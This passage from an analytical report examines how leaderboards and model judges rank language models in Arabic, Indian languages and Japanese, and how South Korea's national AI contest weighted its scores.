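| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Fanar 8.7B | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| Jais 13B | 3 | 16 | 17 |
| SILMA-9B | 1 | 17 | 18 |

Across all 22 models, the rank correlation with the human order is about 0.38 for text overlap and 0.90 for the judge. The judge and the human voters also had the same seven models at the top, though in a different order. A judge like this can separate strong models from weak ones, but it may order models with similar scores differently from human voters.

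Al-Matham and colleagues point out that Gemini agreed with the average human mark more closely (0.92) than the people agreed with each other (0.75). Averaging three people's marks cancels out many of their individual quirks, which makes the average easier to match than any one person's marks. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that Gemini is a better marker than a person.

BALSAM now uses only the model judge. TII's QIMMA still scores written answers with BERTScore, according to *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*. QIMMA's version relies on a language model trained for Arabic and may work better than the one BALSAM tried, but QIMMA's scores for explanations of poems need the same kind of human check.

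### PARIKSHA

The judge in BALSAM was a fairly recent model and did well in one language. PARIKSHA, a 2024 study from Microsoft and the data company Karya, tested an older judge, GPT-4, in ten Indian languages. Watts and colleagues used 21,690 pairs of replies to compare and 8,640 single replies to score. Three native speakers and GPT-4 assessed each item, giving 90,990 human judgments and 30,330 from GPT-4. Karya recruits workers from all over India, many from rural and marginalised communities.

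PARIKSHA's results are based on only 20 questions per language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. All 4,180 Hindi comparisons reuse the same 20. The study is therefore much better evidence of how far GPT-4 agrees with people than of which model is best at Hindi.

The study compared the human and GPT-4 rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

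| Language | Rankings from pairwise comparisons | Rankings from single marks |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Malayalam | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Marathi | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Odia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Kannada | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Tamil | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Telugu | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Punjabi | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Bengali | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.65 |

A τ of 0.76 means that people and GPT-4 put about 88% of model pairs in the same order. For single marks in Bengali, the share was about 72%. Each language had only 12 to 20 models, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

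GPT-4 agreed with people less often on individual replies, especially when it marked one reply at a time. In that setting, the average kappa between GPT-4 and people was 0.31, compared with 0.49 between people. GPT-4's agreement with people fell to 0.24 on the cultural questions.

Marathi is an interesting case. GPT-4's agreement with people on individual pairs was among the lowest, yet the two rankings were very similar. This can happen when a judge's mistakes are random. If a model deserves to win a share p of its comparisons and the judge picks the wrong winner with probability e, the model's observed share is

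e + (1 − 2e)p

With e = 0.2, a model that should win 60% of comparisons wins 56%. Its lead shrinks from 70 rating points to 42, but it stays ahead. More comparisons can make up for the extra noise, but they can't correct for a judge whose mistakes favour a particular model.

### Nejumi

Nejumi, a Japanese leaderboard from the American software company Weights & Biases, combines judged conversations with fixed-answer tests. Most of the fixed-answer questions in *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard3* come from llm-jp-eval, with 100 from each dataset. The conversations come from the Japanese version of MT-Bench, which uses a model judge. The total is the average of two scores, one for language ability and one for alignment, which includes following instructions, ethics and bias.

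MT-Bench provides the whole score for expression and reasoning and part of the score for maths, extracting information and general knowledge. If the ten language categories count equally, MT-Bench determines between 10% and 25% of the total. A model that is excellent at conversation can't make up for a poor result on the fixed-answer tests.

The two parts can rank models very differently. *Evaling llm-jp-eval (evals are hard)* describes an older Nejumi ranking in which a 14-billion-parameter model from the company Lightblue was the best open model on Japanese MT-Bench but scored only 0.14 out of 1 on llm-jp-eval. Much of this gap was due to answer format. The scoring program often accepted only an exact answer, so a model could get zero for replying in Japanese where the test expected an English label.

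The LLM-jp model trained on jaster showed the opposite pattern, doing well on llm-jp-eval but poorly in open-ended conversation. Both models are extreme cases, but South Korea's old leaderboard was also a poor guide to how well models wrote.

It helps to publish MT-Bench scores separately from fixed-answer test scores. Weights & Biases' *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard 4* (2025) lists an average for each beside the total. Swallow LLM, the project behind the Japanese version of Llama, also reports them separately.

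National programmes also quote judged scores. In April 2026, NII, the institute at the centre of LLM-jp, announced that its LLM-jp-4 models had beaten GPT-4o in "Japanese-language understanding", as measured by Japanese MT-Bench. GPT-4o was almost two years old by then, and a judge's rating of a conversation is a rather narrow measure of understanding.

### Judges and their relatives

Judges tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. In PARIKSHA, GPT-4 ranked 1.4 places higher on average when it was also the judge, the largest rise among 11 models. Inception looked for the same bias by having four models mark one another's answers for AraGen:

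| Model marked | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 84.4 | 84.3 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.6 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.9 | 72.2 | 62.9 | 64.0 |

The last row shows the clearest sign of bias. OpenAI's two judges gave GPT-4o-mini about 7 to 9 points more than the other judges did, although GPT-4o and Claude gave the other three models almost identical scores. Second place also depended on the judge, with GPT-4o and Llama each ranking itself second. Every judge ranked Claude first, including the three that were not Claude models.

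A group of judges helps only if their biases differ. Inception tried a group and got the same ranking as with single judges, at a higher cost.

BALSAM adds only weak evidence that model judges favour their own developer's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from seventh place with human markers to second with a Gemini judge, but the people marked only a small sample of the questions that the judge marked. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has no connection to Google, also rose, by seven places.

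### Length, style and grammar

Human voters and model judges both tend to prefer longer replies. In PARIKSHA, when one reply was 40 to 100 words longer than the other, GPT-4 chose it about 60% of the time, and people favoured length slightly more. If length alone caused this, a developer could gain about 70 rating points by making its model's replies longer. But the preference could be partly justified, because longer replies may also contain more useful detail.

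AraGen discourages padding with a conciseness mark, but this makes up only a sixth of the score. BALSAM goes further by having the judge mark only the extracted answer. This removes the advantage of length, but it also means the judge doesn't assess the fluency of the full reply. Al-Matham and colleagues list fluency among the things BALSAM doesn't yet measure.

Style is harder to separate from quality. Watts and colleagues noticed that people preferred replies that were friendly and well formatted, used everyday language and gave examples. A good assistant should probably do all of this, but votes are less reliable when a pleasant style hides a wrong answer, or when a developer tunes a special version to please voters, as Meta did with Llama 4.

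A judge that is weak in a language will miss faults that native speakers would notice. GPT-4 was worse than people at spotting grammatical mistakes in Indian languages and generally gave higher marks. It was also easily misled by made-up claims stated confidently. When human markers found made-up claims in both replies, GPT-4 still chose a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people.

Today's judges are much better than GPT-4 was, but their improvement is less well documented in Odia or Bengali than in English. The more recent grading study in seven languages, described earlier, found that the wording of the instructions affected accuracy most in Urdu.

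### Indic LLM-Arena and its voters

Letting native speakers vote avoids the problem of a judge that doesn't know the language. AI4Bharat, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, opened Indic LLM-Arena in November 2025 for this purpose. Visitors type or speak a question in any language or mix of languages, see replies from two unnamed models, and pick the better reply or declare a tie. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. Visitors can also chat with a single model or compare models they choose, according to Analytics Vidhya's *We Judged AI Models for Indian Experiences with the all-new Indic LLM-Arena* (2025).

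AI4Bharat was still collecting votes for its overall ranking, and it also plans separate rankings for each language, subject and type of task. It is not clear how far it has got. In August 2026, AI4Bharat and Josh Talks AI launched Voice of India, a broader platform that tests speech, document processing, safety and Indian legal reasoning as well as language models, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026).

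Google Cloud provides the arena's computing credits, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Cloud & IIT Madras Launch Indic Arena*, and Google's Gemini models compete in it. Voters don't see the models' names, so a sponsor can't easily influence individual votes. But the operator still decides which models to admit and how often each one appears.

People who vote on such a site are rarely typical users. They have to hear about it, have time for it and be comfortable typing or speaking to a chatbot. So a farmer in rural Maharashtra, one example AI4Bharat gives of its intended users, may be less likely to vote than a software developer in Pune. PARIKSHA avoided this by paying people to take part, but could then afford only a few questions.

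A small language community can collect thousands of votes from volunteers. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that about 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes in a Basque project over 14 days, or nearly eight each. Basque speakers of any level could join, but they first had to state their education and command of the language, which makes it possible to check whether fluent speakers and learners prefer the same models.

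The Basque voters also judged language quality separately, because some models didn't write good Basque. On a site with a single overall vote, a model could win for better facts despite clumsy grammar, or for better grammar despite weaker facts, and the ranking wouldn't show which.

Some voters may want their own country's model to win. Hiding the models' names makes this harder, but a voter can ask a model who made it. If 5% of voters recognise a national model and always choose it, its share of votes against an equally good rival rises from 50% to 52.5%, a gain of about 17 rating points. If 10% do, the gain is about 35 points. There is no good estimate of how common patriotic voting is, but the Basque organisers had to look for bad actors and ban them, using automatic rules and manual checks.

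### When a judge is worth using

The main argument for using judges despite these biases is that they catch faults multiple-choice tests miss, such as the stray symbols and mixed languages in the reply from one of South Korea's top-ranked models. They can also expose a model that picks the right legal principle from four options but can't explain it.

This argument is most convincing when the judge has a checked answer to compare with. In Stanford CRFM's leaderboard for business use in Arabic, models solve finance problems and give a number, which a judge marks as right or wrong. The judge needs little Arabic for this, and a model can't score 25% by guessing, as it could on a four-option multiple-choice test. BALSAM's judge also did well at marking short answers. GPT-4 did less well as a judge in PARIKSHA, where it had to rely much more on its own knowledge, though the older model and the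 different languages may explain some of the gap.

SILMA's *ABBL* scores some answers without a judge, using more than 20 fixed rules, including one for Arabic vowel marks. Judges score the rest, following instructions written for each skill.

The argument for model judges is weakest when they assess fluency, tone and local culture in languages they handle poorly. National programmes most often claim these same qualities for their models. Watts and colleagues conclude that such evaluations still need people, at least alongside a model judge.

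Checking a model judge against people can be cheap. PARIKSHA paid 10 rupees per judgment, each of which took about five minutes. At that rate, the 16,764 human marks that BALSAM collected would cost about 168,000 rupees, or roughly $2,000. Hiring markers in the Gulf would cost more, but probably still very little compared with training a national model.

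## What first place means and who decides it

At the start of 2026, three models from the United Arab Emirates could each claim to be the best in Arabic. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI, 2025) and its partners had released Jais 2 as "the world's leading open-weight Arabic Large Language Model". TII had announced Falcon-H1 Arabic, and LLM-X, from the Dubai company Arabic.AI, was at the top of HELM Arabic. Each model came first on a different leaderboard, so the claims don't contradict each other. In each case, the developer or one of its partners had helped create the leaderboard.

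| Model | First on | Developer's role in the leaderboard | Main limit on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B | AraGen | Inception, a co-developer of Jais, runs it | First among Arabic models |
| Falcon-H1 Arabic 34B | Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard | TII helped to launch it | Open-weight models only |
| LLM-X | HELM Arabic | Arabic.AI was a partner in the project | No reasoning before answering |

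Developers tend to omit such limits when they repeat a result. Cerebras, the American chip company that helped to build Jais 2, claims the best AraGen result "for Arabic models". The technical paper, *Jais 2 family*, calls the models the best-performing on AraGen in its overview, without that restriction. To interpret a first place, a reader needs to know which models could enter, whether they could reason before answering, their size class, when the comparison took place and which tests it used.

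### HELM Arabic

HELM Arabic looks like the most independent of the three leaderboards, because Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs it. For the first version, published in December 2025, Mai and colleagues used seven existing tests. LLM-X had the highest average and came first on every test except ArabicMMLU, so its lead probably isn't just luck.

Arabic.AI was a partner in the project and sells LLM-X, also known as Pronoia. The company announced the leaderboard in *Arabic.AI partners with Stanford to launch the first holistic benchmark for Arabic* (2026), and Stanford acknowledges the collaboration in its own post. In these announcements, neither partner explains who chose the tests or who paid for the work. Arabic.AI had claimed to lead in Arabic before. Its founding company, Tarjama, launched it in April 2025 with Pronoia V2, a model that supposedly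 outperformed GPT-4o, according to Arab News' *Tarjama launches Arabic.AI based on model that outperforms GPT-4o in Arabic* (2025).

The most important rule was about reasoning, often called thinking, which many recent models write out before they answer. Mai and colleagues switched this off where they could and excluded models that always reason. There is a good case for this rule, because reasoning takes time and costs money, and a bank that needs instant replies may want to know how well a model does without it.

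But the rule also kept out some of the strongest competitors. The five best models in Artificial Analysis' *Arabic Language*, a ranking from a company that tests AI models, were as follows in early 2026:

| Model | Arabic score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 |

Three of the five belong to Google's Gemini 3 series, which Stanford says was excluded from the later, enterprise version of HELM Arabic. The two Claude models got their scores with reasoning switched on and would have had to compete in a weaker form, without it. HELM Arabic therefore can't show whether LLM-X would have beaten all five.

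LLM-X's Arabic-specific competitors were also old, with the newest family dating from October 2024. Middle East AI News' *Stanford CRFM collabs with Arabic AI for HELM Arabic leaderboard* notes that the Jais models on the leaderboard were 2024 releases, although Jais 2 came out in December 2025. Mai and colleagues suggest that age may explain why the Arabic-specific models did badly.

In June 2026, Stanford disclosed a bug in the first version. The program had left the passages out of passage-based questions in ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA. Fixing this changed some scores slightly.

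The seven tests are public, and outsiders can't check whether LLM-X's training data includes the questions. The same is true of other closed models, but Arabic.AI presumably knew earlier than its competitors which tests would count. The result shows only that LLM-X did best on these tests, among the models Stanford tried, when no model could reason before answering.

### The enterprise version

The second version, HELM Arabic Enterprise, appeared in May 2026 with entirely different tests. Stanford CRFM chose six tasks that resemble office work and weighted them equally. In the first, a model turns a short summary into a corporate or financial news article, and a judge checks whether the article invents facts, leaves out important ones or departs from the requested style. Three others cover finance, and the last two cover United Arab Emirates law, one with the relevant statute in the prompt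 and one without it. A model judge grades four of the six.

This version fixes some weaknesses of the first. Models have to write their answers, and Arabic legal experts wrote the legal questions. But half the score comes from finance questions that the project machine-translated from English-language textbooks. Another third comes from questions on the law of a single country, which would be much less useful to an Egyptian bank than to a bank in that country.

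LLM-X came first again, with an average of 0.826 out of 1. Google's Gemma 4 31B was the best open-weight model and third overall, with 0.738. LLM-X had the top score on four of the six tasks. Its average implies that its scores on the other two total about 1.66, compared with 1.74 for the best scores on those tasks, so it was close to the top there too. Even LLM-X scored only 0.495 on law without the statute.

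Reasoning was still turned off, which Stanford says keeps the comparison fair. But turning it off matters more here than in the first version because one task requires multi-step financial calculations, and the best score on that task was 0.753. The Arabic-specific competitors were again well over a year old, according to Middle East AI News' *Stanford, Arabic.AI launch Arabic Enterprise AI benchmark*.

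The result is decent evidence that LLM-X writes good formal Arabic and is worth trying for business use in the Emirates, but it can't establish that LLM-X is the best Arabic model a company can buy. Arabic.AI, which is one of the vendors, nevertheless recommends the leaderboard for "vendor comparison" in *Arabic.AI and Stanford CRFM expand Arabic AI benchmarking with HELM Arabic Enterprise*.

### How settings change the result

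Alibaba's Qwen3-235B shows how far a model's position can depend on the leaderboard. It was the best open-weight model in the first version of HELM Arabic, with an average score of 0.786. In the longer results table of *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, it is 26th on TII's QIMMA, just behind a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The two leaderboards share only two tests, so some of the difference may come from the questions. But much of it probably comes from QIMMA's scoring method, which doesn't let models reason before answering multiple-choice questions.

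OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did even worse, scoring 28% on QIMMA's version of ArabicMMLU. Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters, scored 39%. TII attributes a smaller gpt-oss model's poor results to limited Arabic ability. The evaluation settings are at least as plausible a cause, because OpenAI designed these models to reason before answering.

The Swallow Project, which ranks models on their performance in Japanese, instead prints each model's reasoning mode next to its name and lists the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B separately. A reader who needs quick replies can then ignore the reasoning models, while other readers can still see how they score.

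### Size classes and dates

Small models are cheaper to run and can work on an organisation's own computers, so it makes sense to rank them separately, but every extra class creates another winner. *SEA-HELM Framework and Leaderboard* (Ngui, 2025) shows that SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's leaderboard for Southeast Asian languages, ranked models with fewer than 10 billion parameters separately from larger ones. The leaderboard covered Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Filipino and Tamil. Ranking both size classes in each of the five languages and overall allows 12 first places, and ranking them on each of the five groups of tests, which include culture and safety, allows many more.

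It isn't always clear which size class a model belongs to. Japan's LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B has about 32 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for any one token. It needs roughly as much memory as other 32-billion-parameter models, but much less computation. Its developers could reasonably compare it with models of either size.

The Swallow Project also builds models, and one of its claims about them shows how easily size classes and release dates can put a ranking in doubt. In February 2026, it reported that its Qwen3 Swallow 32B was the best open model with 32 billion parameters or fewer on a set of English tasks (Swallow Project, 2026). The project's own list of models says it has 33 billion. The list also shows that Alibaba had released Qwen3.5-27B four days before the announcement, and Swallow didn't add results for the Qwen3.5 series until May. The claim may have been out of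 date when it appeared, although nobody had done anything wrong.

Leaderboards change too. In its May update, Swallow replaced a maths test that had become too easy, added instruction-following tests to the average, switched to a newer model as judge and stopped testing some older models. A model could therefore fall from fifth in April to eighth in June without getting worse relative to the others.

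### Three launch claims

In January 2026, TII described its Falcon-H1 Arabic family as "the leading Arabic AI model currently available", according to Bernama. *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (Hugging Face, 2026), a post by TII, compares the 34-billion-parameter version with Llama 3.3 70B and AceGPT-v2 32B, and the smaller versions with models such as Qwen3-8B, Fanar and ALLaM. All of these competitors are open-weight models. TII ran the tests itself, using different software from the leaderboard's, and says the change of software typically shifts scores by less than a point.

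TII was fair to at least one competitor. It tested a newer version of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, which scored higher than the version on the leaderboard. TII also reported that its largest model scored around 53 on AraDiCE, a set of dialect and culture tests, slightly below its 7-billion-parameter model.

The claim is reasonable if "Arabic AI model" means an open-weight model built for Arabic. A ministry choosing an assistant would want a wider comparison, and the five leaders in Artificial Analysis's Arabic ranking all came from Google and Anthropic. Falcon's score of 75 and Gemini's 93 come from different tests, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. In a more direct comparison, using multiple-choice questions from MBZUAI's Arabic finance test, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 80.5% and four Arabic models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged between 52% and 62%. Falcon wasn't among them. With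 34 billion parameters, it would probably do better than those four, but it would have to beat the best of them by about 18 points to match Gemini.

**LLM-jp-4.** NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* is subtitled "Surpassing GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B on Several Standard Benchmarks". The education and science ministry funded the work. LLM-jp tested the models with its own evaluation software and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. The model card, Kiyomaru's *llm-jp-4-8b-thinking*, also includes scores at a lower reasoning setting and a score for GPT-5.4 itself, both of which the announcement omits.

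| Model | Japanese MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.87–8.98 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B, medium reasoning | 7.82 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B, low reasoning | 7.57 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B, medium reasoning | 7.54 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.33 |
| GPT-4o | 7.29 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B, low reasoning | 7.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.14 |

The smaller LLM-jp model beats GPT-4o at medium reasoning but loses to it at low reasoning. Its 0.25-point lead at medium reasoning may be luck, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions. If the gap between two models' scores typically varies by 2 points from question to question, the standard error of the average gap is 2/√80 = 0.22, almost as large as the lead. The larger model's lead of 0.53 is more convincing.

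GPT-5.4 scored more than a point higher than both. It graded its own answers, so bias could explain some of its lead, but probably not all. Swallow LLM had already found that an earlier model, GPT-5, scored close to the maximum on each of six Japanese tasks.

Qwen3-8B is a sensible comparison for an 8-billion-parameter model, and beating it with openly available training data is an achievement. The comparison with GPT-4o mainly makes the headline more impressive. NII repeated it in *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの構築およびチューニング並びに透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*, its report to the state programme that supplied the computing.

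India's Sarvam, which the IndiaAI Mission supports, announced at a government-hosted summit that its 105-billion-parameter model, Sarvam-105B, outperformed DeepSeek R1, a much larger Chinese model. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, so R1 was no longer a current competitor. In a test Sarvam designed itself, its model also won 90% of head-to-head comparisons in Indian languages, according to Build Fast with AI's *Sarvam-105B* (2026), which calls the model the "highest-performing open model for Indian languages at its parameter class".

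A model's win rate depends on its opponents. A model that beats each of nine weak rivals in 95% of comparisons and a strong one in 45% averages 90%, even though it loses to the strong one more often than it wins.

The model card *Sarvam-105B* compares Sarvam AI's model with three open-weight models of similar size, from the Chinese companies Zhipu and Alibaba and from OpenAI. On eight tests of reasoning and working as an agent, Sarvam's model came first in three, second in four and last in one, a test of fixing software. These are good results for a young company, but none of the eight tests is in an Indian language.

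For Indian languages, the most useful outside check is the mixed-text study by Das and colleagues, in which Sarvam's smaller 30-billion-parameter model finished behind Claude Opus 4.6 and ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash. The lead over Gemini could be chance, since all the items come from 700 originals, but a small Indian model was at least competitive with a current commercial one. Sarvam's larger model may well be better, but Smartprix's *Sarvam AI Just Made India's Most Credible Argument for Sovereign AI* is right that its results need independent checks.

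### Operators that also build models

Arabic.AI was a partner in HELM Arabic, but several developers run leaderboards themselves. TII runs QIMMA and builds Falcon, and QIMMA's nine authors include all eight people TII credits with Falcon-H1 Arabic. Inception runs AraGen and builds Jais. Upstage helped launch the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard and builds Solar. AI Singapore runs SEA-HELM and builds SEA-LION, and Ngui, who presented SEA-HELM, is also an author of the model's paper, *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues).

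An operator can unintentionally favour its own model, most easily through its choice of tests. Engineers develop a model with tests they trust and then naturally pick the same ones for a leaderboard. When TII launched Falcon-H1 Arabic in January 2026, it reported scores on 3LM, ArabCulture and AraDiCE. By April, QIMMA included material from all three. TII created 3LM, which supplies three of the 14 scores in QIMMA's average, or 21% of the result.

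The operator's staff may also know the questions on a hidden test, as Inception's do for AraGen. This can help their model even if they never train on the questions, because someone who knows that the next set contains a lot of grammar may treat grammar as important when planning the next model. An operator can also test its own model privately as often as it likes, even if it limits everyone else to one entry a month.

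Errors also get unequal attention. If Falcon had scored almost zero for explaining poems, as Qatar's Fanar did on QIMMA, TII would almost certainly have looked for the cause before publishing.

Even comparisons between leaderboards can have this problem. TII rated eight Arabic leaderboards on five properties, including whether they test programming, and QIMMA was the only one with all five. In the paper, TII says AraGen lacks quality validation, but the version of the table Hugging Face published lists AraGen as having it.

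The best defence of these operators is that few other organisations could do the work. A good Arabic leaderboard needs Arabic-speaking researchers, engineers and a lot of computing power, and organisations that have all three often build models. Many operators also publish their code and results. HELM Arabic releases every prompt and response, and QIMMA releases the models' individual answers, so competitors can look for scoring mistakes. This is a strong safeguard against errors like the missing passages. It is weaker against a biased choice of tests, because the scores can be accurate even if the choice is biased. The published material also can't show what a developer did during training.

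Some operators have also published bad results for their own models. In MBZUAI's finance test, Jais-2-8B had the lowest multiple-choice average of the four Arabic models, although MBZUAI helped build it. Swallow reported that one of its new models, Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B, had a lower average score in English than the baseline. Both developers had a stronger model to promote, which makes such results easier to publish.

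Kiyomaru, Sugiyama and colleagues collected 1,498 votes on ten models over about seven months for *LLM-jp Chatbot Arena*. Voters preferred the Japanese replies of foreign models, including gpt-oss, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, to those of LLM-jp's own model, LLM-jp-3.1. With about 300 votes per model, the site could detect only fairly large differences.

A good result on a competitor's leaderboard is more persuasive than one on a developer's own. TII left Falcon out of the main results table in its QIMMA paper. Inception's Jais-2-70B came first in that table, with the top score on five of the 14 tests. Its lead over Qwen2.5-72B was tiny, so coming first means little. But TII had no reason to favour Jais, so this result is better evidence of the model's strength in Arabic than its first place on AraGen.

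## How rewards for rank distort measurement

Small samples, leaked questions and biased judges would distort rankings even if nobody cared who came first. Rewards may make the distortion worse. The argument for this, which builds on Goodhart's law, goes as follows:

1. Developers gain from a high rank.
2. Training for the test raises a model's rank more cheaply than making the model better.
3. The operator cannot tell these two things apart.
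4. Competition therefore pushes scores up faster than ability.

Suppose two teams have ten weeks left before a test. A week of general training adds half a point to both a model's ability and its score. A week of practice on tasks like those in the test adds two points to the score but only a tenth of a point to ability. A team that practises for all ten weeks raises its score by 20 points and its model's ability by 1, while a team that sticks to general training raises both by 5. The practising team would win even if its model had started 14 points behind.

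Rewards for rank can inflate scores without changing the ranking. If training for the test helps both teams equally, the one that started ahead still ranks first, though both scores overstate the models' ability and both models are worse than they could have been. The ranking can become wrong when some teams train for the test more, or more effectively, than others.

South Korea's national contest is unusually useful for testing this argument because the state gave computing power to the winners and later published every team's scores. But one contest with a handful of teams is too little evidence to estimate how large the effect usually is.

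### The first round

Five teams entered, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Digital Today reports that the science ministry and the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) settled the rules of the January 2026 round in several meetings with the teams. Benchmarks made up 40 of the 100 points and came in three parts, one of them from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), the state body that helped launch the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard.

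| Part | Points | What it tested | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIA's own tests | 10 | Maths, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety | LG and SK Telecom, 9.2 |
| Common global tests | 20 | 13 well-known benchmarks, including agent tasks, maths and following instructions | LG, 14.4 |
| Individual global tests | 10 | Five benchmarks that compare a team's model with the foreign model it was aiming to match | LG and Upstage, 10.0 |

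Agent tasks are jobs that a model carries out in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line.

The contestants therefore had a say in how the ministry would measure them. This made the rules easier to accept but also gave each team a reason to argue for tests that suited its model. The individual part is the hardest to interpret. If LG and Upstage were aiming at different foreign models, their equal marks don't mean that their own models were equally good.

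Ten outside experts could award up to 35 points, and 49 AI professionals could award up to 25. LG came first with both groups and scored 90.2 in total.

NC AI had a low benchmark score and dropped out. The ministry also removed Naver, whose scores were high enough, because it judged that Naver's model was not independent. The rules required each team to start from fresh parameters and do all the training itself, so adapting a foreign model was not enough. Experts checked this by reading the teams' technical reports and training logs.

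The ministry had planned to remove only one team, so it reopened the contest for one newcomer and chose the start-up Motif Technologies. Five of the eight judges on the selection panel had sat on earlier panels, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. Members of parliament criticised the overlap in October. Their criticism of the process is fair, but the overlap gives little reason to suspect a bias against Motif, since this panel chose Motif.

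### The second round

For the August 2026 round, the ministry replaced both sets of global tests with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a single score from the company whose Arabic ranking Gemini led. The index counted for 25 points and NIA's tests for 15. Expert scores still counted for 35. The 25 points for users now came from two panels, 15 from AI professionals and 10 from members of the public.

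The ministry used a version of the index that combines nine tests. Agent tasks make up 34% of the score, coding 24%, scientific reasoning 24% and general abilities 18%, according to Lee Seung-hyun, the Gachon University teacher who had warned against giving the index too much weight. Artificial Analysis runs all the tests itself rather than relying on developers' figures.

Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the results for each team:

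| | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, original score out of 100 | 35.0 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 47.4 |
| Index, out of 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA's tests, out of 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts, out of 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| AI professionals, out of 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Public, out of 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

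The ministry eliminated Motif, which came first on the index by 10 points but last on everything else. It kept LG, which came last on the index in August after leading all three benchmark parts in January, tied for first in two of them.

LG's total also fell from 90.2 to 69.0, but the tests and scoring had changed, so the drop doesn't mean that its model got worse. For the same reason, comparing the two rounds can't show whether scores rose faster than ability.

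### Motif's objection

The ministry did not publish all these figures until August 27. On August 18 it announced only averages and the gaps between first and fourth place, and two days later it named the top team in each part. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* reports that the ministry initially withheld the details because it felt that naming the winners in January had given them more recognition than their scores justified and had risked stigmatising the others.

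Motif at first accepted its elimination, then filed an objection nine days later, though it didn't ask for a place in the third round. 유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, suggests that Motif changed its mind partly for commercial reasons, because a company that sells AI models would not want a government verdict that its model is hard to use.

*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif asked for the detailed scores, the experts' reasons and a reassessment. Motif also asked whether the users had judged the models without seeing who made them, which they had not.

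Motif complained that the scoring had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about 4 points. Lee Seung-hyun defended the narrowing as a sensible correction, arguing that nobody knows exactly what a gap of a few points on the index means. But the gap narrowed only because the ministry had to divide each index score by four to fit a 100-point scale into 25 points. Motif's real disagreement was with the 25% weight, which the ministry had announced in advance with the teams' consent.

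The ministry promised a decision within 15 days. 서 reports that the ministry said it would mainly look for faults in procedure, so the objection was unlikely to make it reconsider what the contest should measure. The release of the full scores, which the other teams agreed to, met one of Motif's demands. The ministry does not seem to have publicised a formal ruling, but the elimination stood. In November, the other three teams were preparing for the third round.

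### How much the weights mattered

If all the teams get nearly the same score on one part of the evaluation, that part hardly affects their order, however many points it carries. The experts had the most points to give, but their scores for the four teams differed by only 2.4, less than the users' scores (5.0) or the index scores (4.1). NIA's scores differed by 0.7.

Motif scored 4.1 points higher than LG on the index but 3.2 points lower overall. It trailed LG by 0.1 points on NIA's tests, 2.4 with the experts, 2.9 with the AI professionals and 1.9 with the public.

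The ministry said that the public panel hadn't decided who was eliminated, and its figures support this, since Motif still comes last if any one of the five parts is left out. But the two user panels together did decide the result. Without them, Motif has 51.7 points and LG has 50.1, so LG is eliminated instead.

The weight of the index could have decided it too. Suppose the index makes up a share w of the total, and the other parts shrink or grow in proportion. Motif earned 53.9 of the 75 points outside the index, or 71.9%, and LG earned 61.2, or 81.6%. Their totals would be:

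Motif = 47.4w + 71.9(1 − w)

LG = 31.0w + 81.6(1 − w)

Motif and LG would have tied if the index's weight, w, satisfied 16.4w = 9.7(1 − w), which gives w = 9.7 / 26.1 ≈ 0.37. With any higher weight, Motif would have overtaken LG.

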